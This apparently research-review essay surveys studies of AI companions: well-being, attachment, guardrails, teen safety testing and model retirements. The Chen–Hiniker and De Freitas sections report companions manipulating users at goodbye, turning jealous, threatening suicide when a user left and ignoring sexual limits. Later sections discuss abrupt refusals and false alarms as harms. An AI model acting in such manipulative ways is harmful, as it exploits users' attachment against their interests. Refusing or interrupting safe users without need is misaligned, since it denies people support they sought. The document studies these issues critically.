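A Stanford-led study published in Nature Human Behaviour asked which users do badly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, which came to 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the donors, 92.9% had had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classified as companionship. (Some of these were probably stories. The researchers acknowledge that romantic role-play can look like companionship when it is really part of a plot.)

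Six questions measured well-being, covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who mainly sought companionship reported lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48, 95% CI −0.70 to −0.25). The difference was larger among people who used chatbots intensively and among those who disclosed more about themselves. People with smaller circles of friends and family were somewhat more likely to seek companionship.

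Overall, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, which seems to contradict the findings on heavy ChatGPT use. The way the researchers measured intensity may explain this. Of the seven questions listed in the paper's supplement, only one is about time per day. Others are about whether people are proud to tell others they use chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Somebody can therefore score high by being enthusiastic, and that enthusiasm may reflect a cheerful temperament more than anything a chatbot did.

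Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than the study can support. The study surveyed people only once, so unhappy people may have sought out AI companions rather than become unhappy by using them. It also found no evidence that companionship changed the link between having a small social network and having low well-being, so in this sample companions did not detectably make up for isolation or make it worse.

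*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the order of events because it surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using the service. Among the 331 still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship had risen from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to have continued. They also later sought more companionship and disclosed more, even after adjustment for how much they had done so at the start.

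People who engaged more intensely with chatbots at the follow-up tended to have lower well-being, after adjusting for their well-being a year earlier. Spending less time with other people mostly explained the link. Each standard deviation of extra intensity was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each standard deviation of extra time in person with about 0.15 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.026 standard deviations of well-being, which hardly anyone would notice, though an average can hide a few people who withdrew from everyone they knew.

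The chatbot may not have caused even this small loss. The researchers measured engagement, time in person and final well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they could not tell which changed first. If someone's friends move away, she may feel worse, see fewer people and talk to Character.AI more. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not return for the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

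### How attachment grows

The Character.AI studies measured how much people used companions but not whether users saw them as having agency. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured perceived agency along with many other impressions. They surveyed 303 companion users, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a generic chatbot called Study Bot. About three quarters stayed to the end.

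Perceived agency, engagement and the feeling of interacting with someone were among the strongest predictors of a companion's psychological impact, which included how close and attached users felt to it and whether they felt bad when they stopped using it. The researchers had designed Study Bot to be generic, but by the third week people's impressions of it had begun to converge on their impressions of their own companions. People apparently carry over much of a companion's character from earlier relationships. If so, giving a chatbot a duller persona might reduce attachment less than its designers hope, at least among people who already have a companion.

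These results are correlations, and they don't show how quickly an ordinary user becomes attached. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that many people start using general-purpose chatbots for emotional support within days. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying court documents and simulated conversations to find a good moment to intervene. Court cases record the worst outcomes in detail but can't show how many similar conversations ended harmlessly.

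### A responsive present, a shared past, a social other

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) gives the fullest account of how comfort turns into dependence. The researchers searched 895,600 Reddit posts from 260 communities for those that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17, and ended up with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped the quotations into topics, and the researchers then interpreted them.

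They argue that people experience an AI relationship as reciprocal for three reasons. The companion responds to what the user has just said. Its memory and consistent manner give the relationship a shared past. It also seems to have feelings and wishes, which makes it appear to be somebody. Fluid interaction accounts for most of the first two, and perceived agency accounts for much of the third. None of this requires the companion to feel or want anything.

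A responsive companion helps by answering when parents and friends can't. One user found it less awkward to try out pronouns with a chatbot than with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt. But users can also come to judge other people against the chatbot's quick, attentive replies. One wrote that the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, and that this had made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Another was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A third had a panic attack after waking to find the site down.

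A user's shared past with a companion makes it harder to replace. One user needed the familiar character back, including its emojis and excited punctuation, and such small details may explain why people grieve when a company updates its model. Another user sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in a chat or offline. After repeated role-play, several users noticed their own personalities drifting towards the characters they played, one of them further than they were comfortable with.

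A companion that seems like a person can give care, and users may then feel they owe it something. One user was happy to have motherly characters to talk to. Another told a character that they would be away for a while, and it seemed upset and reluctant to let them go. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real" (a paraphrase by Namvarpour and colleagues, who reworded the posts they quote to protect the people who wrote them). Knowing that the companion was artificial didn't remove the guilt, so a message reminding users that they are talking to an AI may not remove it either.

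Dependence here means more than frequent use. A teenager who talks to a character for an hour every evening and still sees friends has a hobby, but the teenager who gave up sleep and schoolwork had lost things most people would value. A time limit based on minutes alone might not distinguish between them.

Forums overrepresent problems, and this study's search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or with trouble in the user's social life. The software that extracted quotations also had instructions to prioritise dependence and difficulty stopping. This selection would have excluded most posts by contented users, so the study can't show how common dependence is.

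The researchers also inferred ages instead of verifying them. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify posts probably written by teenagers, based on clues such as a stated age or mentions of parents and exams. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the teenage labels were correct, but about a quarter of the posts that should have had the label were missed. Some of the posters are therefore likely to be young adults, and some teenagers' posts will be missing because they never mentioned school. For these reasons, Namvarpour and colleagues call the posts "teen relevant" and don't generalise to teenagers as a group. This limit matters for laws on minors, which need evidence about that age group.

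### When initiative becomes pressure

Part of a companion's appeal is that it seems to want the user's company, but this can also become a reason for the user not to leave. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people about romances they had with AI companions when they were around 18 to 25, and 13 also shared chat excerpts. The researchers coined the term "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, to benefit the product at the user's expense.

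Some of the pressure was mild. When one man told his companion that her words had made him feel better, she asked him to describe the feeling and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. Another participant decided to delete her app after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged back in several years later for the study, the companion said it had missed her.

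Other companions interfered with users' lives. One became jealous when a woman mentioned her boyfriend, so she started calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend". While she was visiting him, she got notifications on her phone asking why she was with somebody else and claiming that the companion "could be better". Another companion told a woman not to wear a dress to a party, and when she tried to end the relationship, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat left her scared to try another AI relationship.

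Companions also ignored users' sexual limits. One woman told her male companion that she disliked how it turned every topic to sex. They argued about this, but it didn't change. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a user who had set up a parent figure that kept making the relationship sexual, and another whose chatbot, when asked to stop, said it would continue. A teenager may learn from such a reply that a refusal is open to negotiation.

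A proposal or a flirtatious message can be welcome when the user is free to turn it down, and several of Chen and Hiniker's participants enjoyed theirs. But in the worst cases, the companion ignored a limit the user had set.

Chen and Hiniker say that the systems are "designed to hold onto users tightly". Their interviews and chat excerpts are good evidence of what companions wrote, but weaker evidence of why they wrote it. The companion that threatened suicide was a character a user had created from a book, in which he had a mental illness. His threats may have come only from imitating the book, not from a plan to keep customers. But the company offered the character without a rule that would have prevented the threats, so it can be responsible for them without having written them.

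### One more thing before you go

People often say goodbye to AI companions, as they do to friends. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye clearly signals to the software that the user is about to leave.

To see how apps respond to the signal, the researchers had GPT-4o hold 200 short conversations with characters on each of six popular apps, and ended each one with a goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, which brings the rate across all six apps to 31%. The tactics did not depend on a long relationship,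 since each conversation had only four exchanges before the goodbye.

The experiment with 1,161 adults tested five of these tactics and found that anger partly explained why people kept writing. A later experiment showed 1,137 people similar exchanges and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the averages.

| Companion's reply to "goodbye" | Further messages from the user | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app |
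|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| It complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| It says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| It says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement increased by up to 14 times. The ratio is large because hardly anyone keeps writing after a friendly goodbye, but the most effective message kept people for about 80 extra seconds. If it worked that well every night, it would take about eight hours a year from the user. That isn't much, and a longer delay might still be harmless to someone who enjoys it.

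But in another experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left expected enjoyment about the same. The promise worked equally well after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. Clingy and forceful replies kept people talking for less time and made them much more inclined to quit.

A company that watches its cancellations would therefore have a reason to drop the clingy lines and keep the teasing ones, since users are unlikely to object to a message they don't experience as pressure. Teasing may also be the hardest tactic to regulate, because friends, too, remember one more thing to say as they are leaving. A rule could instead forbid the software from using a goodbye as a trigger. The companion could still bring up the same thing the next day.

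The experiments have clear limits. The researchers told participants to say goodbye to a chatbot they had met minutes earlier. Participants had no outside reason to leave, such as a bedtime or a bus to catch, and no attachment to make leaving painful. Guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed, but the researchers hadn't expected it to after a single conversation. By contrast, the people in Chen and Hiniker's study who comforted their companions had known them for months.

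### Which causes have researchers tested?

Knox and colleagues connect harmful traits in companions to their possible causes and to harms such as reduced autonomy, deception and poorer human relationships. The possible causes include commercial incentives, training data that already contains the trait, efforts to make a character believable, and designing for what users want now even when they would reject it on reflection. Their example of the last is giving a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to stop smoking.

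They discuss four traits in detail. A companion may have no natural endpoint to its relationships, be vulnerable to its maker shutting the product down, be anxious about abandonment, or make people feel protective of it. They mention fourteen others more briefly. They drew on reported incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and they present the causal links as hypotheses.

Of these qualities, anxiety about abandonment has come closest to being tested directly. People took longer to leave after the reply in which a companion claimed to exist only for them, so a single anxious message can slightly affect what people do. Researchers have not randomly assigned some people an anxious companion for months and compared their autonomy or friendships with those of other users.

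The evidence that commercial incentives drive these tactics is mixed. Flourish, which had a wellness mission and no premium add-ons at the time, used none of them, which fits the hypothesis. But Chai carried advertising, which rewards long sessions, and used the tactics less than half as often as Replika, which had no advertising. Incentives may matter a lot and still not explain the differences between companions. Testing this properly would require changing a company's targets and checking whether its characters became clingier.

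The follow-up of Character.AI users suggests a small harm to human relationships, while the 21-day trial found no overall effect on them. Both findings could be right, because three weeks of assigned chats may have less effect than a year of voluntary use. Evidence on protectiveness still comes from interviews and posts. Evidence on what happens when a company shuts down a companion is also mainly observational, since few researchers would take away people's companions at random.

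The lack of a natural ending may be the easiest of the four traits to test. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of the companion if the user could no longer talk to it. They also mention the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s that upset children by dying when they neglected it. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and left. A company could offer some users a companion designed to end the relationship on good terms, then check whether they feel better a few months later than users who had to delete theirs.

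## What do guardrails do to a conversation, and do they work?

A company that wants its companions to let people leave can train the model to say a plain goodbye, tell it to do so in its instructions, or check every farewell before the user reads it. These are guardrails, and companies combine them with other safety interventions, such as crisis messages and age limits. Users may never notice some of these, while others make the companion seem like a stranger.

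### Six kinds of protection

| Kind | When it acts | What the user sees | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | In every reply | Only the reply | Tone, for all users |
| Written instructions | In every reply, as part of the text the model receives | Only the reply | Tone and permitted topics |
| Checks on messages | Before or after the user sees a reply | Nothing, a replaced reply or a notice | Timing, if the reply has to wait |
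| Rerouting | When a check marks a conversation as sensitive | A different manner, sometimes with a label | Tone, possibly timing, and control over which model answers |
| Crisis messages | When the model or a check detects possible danger | Helpline details, in the reply or in a banner | Tone, if they are part of the reply |
| Time and age limits | At a set hour, after long use, or when the user seems to be a minor | A reminder, a closed app or a more restricted version | Control over when and how to talk |

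None of these has to erase what the companion remembers, though the memories may seem less familiar when a different model is using them.

Training limits into the model probably disrupts a conversation less than other guardrails do, because users can't easily tell those limits from the companion's character. In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. A user could see that as a friend being stubborn. But training changes the model for everyone, including people who never needed the protection.

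Written instructions can apply to one group of users, such as teenagers. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026 for 13- to 17-year-olds. This version uses the ordinary model with added prompts, settings, interface features and classifiers (small programs that sort messages, for example into risky and safe). Under OpenAI's published rules, the model should not take part in first-person violent role-play with minors. When testers asked for a scene in which a woman threatens to harm herself, ChatGPT refused, then began acting it out in its next sentence.

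A separate check doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm, so someone writing a despairing character may set it off too. If a check has to finish before the user sees the reply, it adds to the delay, which matters most in voice conversations.

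Rerouting passes a sensitive conversation to a different model. OpenAI included it in an October 2025 update to ChatGPT, according to eMHIC's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Improve Handling of Sensitive Mental Health Conversations*. The software can give the new model the same history and stored notes, so Theo might still know all about Ines's sister but talk about her with less familiarity.

A crisis message can interrupt a conversation or appear beside it. Claude.ai shows a banner that offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or resources for the user's country, and the conversation can continue underneath. Anthropic says these services receive no information about what the user discussed with Claude. This protects privacy, but someone who has just spent an hour explaining what is wrong has to explain it again to whoever they contact.

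Time and age limits don't require judging each message. Parents can set "Quiet Hours" when a teenager with a linked account can't use ChatGPT. ChatGPT is also supposed to estimate users' ages and move minors to the teen version. Common Sense Media tested this on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, with about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but it never switched an account to the teen version.

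### Missed crises and false alarms

Suppose Ines writes to Theo, "I can't do this any more." She may mean her job, the quarrel with her sister or her life. If the system does nothing, it may miss a person in danger, but if it replaces Theo's reply with a helpline number, it may interrupt someone who is safe. A detector typically gives each conversation a score, and the company chooses the score at which the system acts. With a lower cut-off, the system misses fewer people in danger but interrupts more people who are safe.

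When real crises are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones even if the detector is very good. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent, according to Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*. Assume, for illustration, that the same share of conversations involves a real crisis. (The true share is probably lower, since someone in crisis may also have ordinary conversations that week.) Assume too that a detector catches 95% of crises and wrongly flags 2% of all other conversations. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

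| | Person in danger | Person not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 19,970 | 21,395 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 978,530 | 978,605 |
| **Total** | **1,500** | **998,500** | **1,000,000** |

The detector classifies about 98% of the conversations correctly, yet about 14 of every 15 that it flags involve no danger. The share of flags that are correct is *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the rate of real crises, *s* is the share of crises caught and *f* is the share of safe conversations wrongly flagged. If *f* fell from 2% to 0.1%, about 59% of flags would be correct. If 2% of a service's conversations involved a crisis, about half of the original detector's flags would be correct.

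Companion users probably get a disproportionate share of false alarms. Someone who talks every night about a dead husband, or plays a doomed heroine, may trigger a detector far more often than someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes.

Whether 14 false alarms for each correct one is too many depends on what an alarm does. A grieving person can easily ignore a banner, and might even be glad of it. A change of model is harder to ignore, and a mistaken message to a parent could start a family argument. False alarms sent to human reviewers take time away from real ones, and reviewers may already be overloaded. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

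### Deaths and lawsuits

The argument for guardrails is that many false alarms are acceptable because missing a real crisis can be fatal. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) describes a Florida teenager who took his own life after months of intensive conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued, alleging that the platform's design had contributed to his decline. Character.AI also faces claims that it encouraged teenagers to be violent towards their families, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Other families are suing Google and OpenAI, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives to harm themselves before they died by suicide. Both companies deny this, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

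A lawsuit gives one side's account, and a death that followed months of chatting may have had other causes. But a company can decide that its companion should never encourage suicide without first settling what caused a particular death. Other users lose almost nothing under such a rule. Measures that also change ordinary conversations are harder to decide on.

Guardrails can protect people who are not in crisis. One person whom Eom and colleagues interviewed used a companion to work through emotions, but it began to bring up a sexual fetish. Nothing the user tried would stop it, so after two or three weeks the user deleted the companion. Another interviewee had lasting nightmares after companions introduced language about sexual violence without warning. Limits on what the companions could say would have given these users the greater control they needed.

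### What the newest tests show

AI companies have made their models much safer in obvious crises. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October 2025 update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. If 10% of responses had fallen short before, 2% to 3.5% would afterwards.

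Independent tests also found large improvements. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It had 157 simulated users, many of them designed as difficult cases, talk to 77 versions of AI models, and automated judges scored the replies. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped people connect with human support. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. (Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for developers, so they may have behaved differently in the apps that people used at the time.)

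The remaining failures often began when users asked for help with a task. Models would help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Models showed a similar weakness in a test with 300 role-plays designed by clinicians, generally handling explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Companions are especially exposed to this problem because people use them so much for storytelling. A check can't easily tell a character's despair from the user's, and interrupting every sad story would annoy many users.

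Models can also recognise a crisis and still respond badly. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one action the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. Better detection would not fix these failures, because the model had already recognised the crisis.

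Models seem to do worse in longer conversations, which is a problem for companions. Models scored 68.5% on *DistressBench* tasks with several turns and 74.2% on tasks with one. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single, clearly high-risk requests, according to ToolNavs. The two tests differ in more than length, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much safety declines over a conversation. But a high score on single high-risk messages is weak evidence that a companion will respond safely after months of conversation with the same user.

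Transluce also compared the models supplied to developers with the apps that the public uses. The apps added banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer. The companies' progress on safety therefore seems to come mostly from the models themselves. This is encouraging for fluid conversation, because a model trained to respond safely can do so without changing its voice.

None of these tests measured whether a real person sought help or felt better, and a model can name the right helpline in a way that discourages people from calling it.

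### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, shortly before the teen version came out. It repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

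| What the response did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave at least one hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed about one in four warranted referrals. The share it made fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six of the 201 prompts, which may be chance. The share of responses that named a hotline fell more, from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts. ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to tell an adult more often than before, which is often good advice but may be little use to someone who is afraid of their father.

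ChatGPT also made the opposite error, giving a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD when the psychiatrists judged that none needed one. Moving a single cut-off for referrals up or down would reduce one error but increase the other. Because ChatGPT gave too many referrals for one condition and too few for others, it could reduce both errors by judging each condition better.

The teen version may have lost some useful questions because OpenAI had promised it would not encourage emotional dependence, and dropping follow-up questions is one way to pursue that aim. Before the launch, nearly every response to the 201 prompts contained a question, generally a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards only 13% did. Responses still ended with invitations to keep talking, including "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing" in a conversation with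 signs of psychosis. Questions like "Are you safe right now?" are meant to protect the user rather than increase engagement, so it would be better to keep them and remove the invitations.

In another conversation, a tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then claimed to have been joking and told ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Users can normally expect to control what a companion remembers, but here deleting the disclosures could have left no sign in the next conversation that anything was wrong.

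Alerts to parents worked no better. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that parent and teenage accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. In the main tests after the launch, hundreds of prompts on one account over several weeks produced two alerts.

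Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences. The testers also did not calculate how often they agreed with one another. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the group's AI institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, though the group says it keeps full editorial independence.

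These limits affect the before-and-after comparison more than the later results alone. ChatGPT failed to suggest a hotline, a professional or any medical resource in about a quarter of cases where psychiatrists thought it should. It was much better at refusing harmful requests. It did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and it refused every explicit request for sexual or romantic role-play.

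### "It feels like a punishment"

Users judge a guardrail partly by how they feel treated. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 adults in November 2025. The sample closely matches the one Eom and Renner had used to describe why people use companions, so the participants are probably the same. One participant described being moved into ChatGPT's safety system after expressing a feeling. The tone changed sharply and a blue badge appeared under the reply. The participant said "It feels like a punishment," and felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling" and no longer in control of a service they were paying for.

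This person had filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing after more than a month. They called the system "digital redlining", after the practice of denying services to whole neighbourhoods, because conversations seemed to become more and more restricted for people who raised sensitive subjects. Another participant had run into filters while discussing female sexual health.

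Another participant preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which gave legal and medical caveats without changing how Gemini talked or limiting what the user could do. This makes sense, because a general caveat about medical advice doesn't single the user out the way a badge that appears just after a confession does. The disclaimer also leaves the user's companion in place.

The participants did not want companies to abandon guardrails. One supported intervention in cases of suicide or paedophilia but objected to guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Several supported age limits, although one of them thought attaching names and birth dates to accounts violated privacy. Eom and colleagues conclude that people wanted interventions to be transparent, proportionate and responsive to the harms they reported.

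These complaints are good evidence that rerouting can hurt someone, but the phrase about punishment comes from one person with a formal grievance against the company. All 20 participants belonged to AI companion communities, so the study could not include people who saw a crisis message, called the number and stopped using their companion, or people who barely noticed the change of model. We also can't tell from the study whether the badge, the new tone or the loss of choice hurt most, though each would need a different remedy.

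### Can a refusal do harm of its own?

Ni and Yang argue that a sudden refusal can harm someone who is already distressed. They call this harm, caused by the protection itself, "abrupt refusal secondary harm". In their account, someone confides in a chatbot, feels understood and comes to trust it. A safety rule then ends the conversation or replaces it with a scripted notice, often when the person most needs steady support. The person takes this as rejection, feels ashamed or abandoned, and may become less willing to seek help, even from people.

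Ni and Yang support this by comparing chatbots with therapists. Professional ethics forbid therapists to abandon a client without a transition, partly because sudden withdrawal can revive old fears of rejection. Attachment theory, which began as an account of infants' bonds with their caregivers, suggests why some people would react more strongly than others. Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot is not a therapist and has no professional duties, but argue that people can come to rely on it in similar ways.

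Ni and Yang's argument is mostly conceptual. They call their paper a viewpoint and illustrate the harm with one anonymous post from the social network RedNote. Its writer had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation and left the writer distressed and helpless. Ni and Yang also cite earlier research in which users called refusals "arbitrary" and said they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". This evidence doesn't show how often refusals leave people worse off, how long the effect lasts, or whether the same people would have been safer if the conversation had continued.

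The account of the participant who felt punished makes the idea more plausible. So does the anger that Cox and colleagues found at blunt objections, though only in imagined situations. It would be unethical to test the idea by abruptly refusing people in a suicidal crisis, but researchers could randomly vary how a companion declines less dangerous requests, then measure people's mood and whether they open the help it offers.

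Even if refusals harm users, that is a reason to refuse differently, for instance with an explanation and a gradual transition, rather than to comply. A companion can be warm and still refuse to help someone hurt themselves. The argument against refusing is strongest where detectors often raise false alarms, because a refusal then harms someone without protecting them from anything.

### Do guardrails fail because attached users stay?

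Most of Eom and colleagues' participants recognised risks such as dependence and stayed anyway. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found the same among 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. The study followed some of these adults over six months through interviews, diaries and group discussions. Such findings might suggest that guardrails can't work on people who are attached to their companions.

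Continued use shows that a guardrail has failed only if the guardrail was meant to make people leave. A warning meant to persuade someone to stop has failed if she reads it and carries on. But most guardrails have other aims. A rule against sexual messages to children succeeds if the companion never sends one, however long the child stays. Continued use can even help a crisis message reach someone, since a person who has deleted the app won't see it.

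The two studies also can't show how often people persist. Eom and colleagues note that their sample excludes people who quit after recognising harm. Vecchione and colleagues recruited people who were already using chatbots at least once a week, though some later set limits or stopped. Neither study compared people who had a guardrail with people who didn't. Attachment can't explain why ChatGPT missed referrals in scripted tests, because the "teenagers" in those tests were professional testers.

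Some users evade limits or move to less restricted services, so one company's rules can protect only some of the people who need them.

Vecchione and colleagues offer a better explanation for persistence: many people have nowhere else to go. Some had given up therapy because they couldn't afford it. One participant wished they had a person to talk to instead of a bot, "but I don't." Warning this participant about the risks of dependence would add little, because it wouldn't give them anyone to talk to.

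They also identify a more serious weakness than users' stubbornness. Safety systems mostly check single exchanges for a crisis, but reliance builds up over weeks of individually harmless messages. Even a perfect suicide detector would not flag a teenager who was slowly giving up sleep and friends for an AI companion. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants couldn't remember how the emotional conversations had started, and noticed them only when wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

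## What happens when a companion is changed, restricted or shut down?

People who rely on an AI companion also rely on the company that runs it, which can replace the model, restrict what the companion may do, lock out some users or close the service. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety concerns, legal pressure or rules set by third parties such as app stores led to 15 of them, so some people lose a companion because of a measure meant to protect them.

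### The same name, a different voice

Suppose the company that makes Theo updates the model overnight. The next evening he still remembers Ines's sister and the film, but he answers in tidy lists and has stopped teasing her. Ines may feel as if a stranger were reading from Theo's notes, even though the company has kept her account, his name and the notes themselves.

Users recognise a companion by its voice, its memory and its habits, such as how it says good morning or when it makes a joke. The company controls the software behind all three. Ines can correct a note or rewrite Theo's instructions, but she can't keep an old model running on the company's servers.

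Do and colleagues therefore distinguish *technical continuity*, meaning the service still works, from *relational continuity*, meaning the user can carry on with the same companion in the ways that sustained the relationship. An update can break relational continuity even if the service still works.

Users disagree about whether a companion is separate from the model it runs on. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) read about 800 Reddit posts, mostly about losing or leaving a companion. Many posters thought of their companion as separate from the software and talked about moving it: "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." A small minority thought the companion was the model. One of them had a "family" of companions on GPT-4o and expected the GPT-5 versions to share the family's memories without being "the same beings". Both views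 are partly right, because users can move notes to a new model, but much of the companion's voice doesn't carry over.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

In February 2023, under pressure over safety and from regulators, Replika blocked erotic role-play with its companions without warning users. The companions kept their names and could still chat about anything else, but users described them as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", as Poonsiriwong and colleagues recount.

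De Freitas and colleagues studied this episode and found that users who felt their companion had become someone else were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. According to Do and colleagues, the study also found that users' mental health worsened, even though they could still access the companion.

Losing one activity could change who a companion is because the companion had appeared to want the user and then turned the user down. The user might wonder whether the companion had lost interest in them, a doubt that people don't face when a photo editor loses a feature.

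In March 2023, user protests led Replika to restore the feature for people who had joined before February. That success is relevant to how users of other services reacted to later losses.

### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users with little warning. After protests, it restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. As Lee and colleagues note, OpenAI also announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow mature content for verified adults, but abandoned this "adult mode" in March 2026.

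The Toronto study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI gives some idea of how people reacted to the loss of GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues scored the forum's posts and comments day by day, using a word list with ratings from 0 to 1 for how pleasant each word is ("valence") and how much control it implies ("dominance"). They fitted one trend up to 7 August and another afterwards, to distinguish a sudden jump from a change of direction. The jump was small, but valence, which had been rising by 0.00017 a day, then fell by 0.00033 a day. That is about a hundredth of the scale each month, too slow for someone visiting the forum for a week to notice. Dominance also turned from a slight rise to a fall.

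The topics people discussed changed faster. The share of threads in which people showed off pictures, songs and other creations fell by about 0.7 standard deviations. The share of threads about model changes and restrictions rose by 0.85 standard deviations and kept growing.

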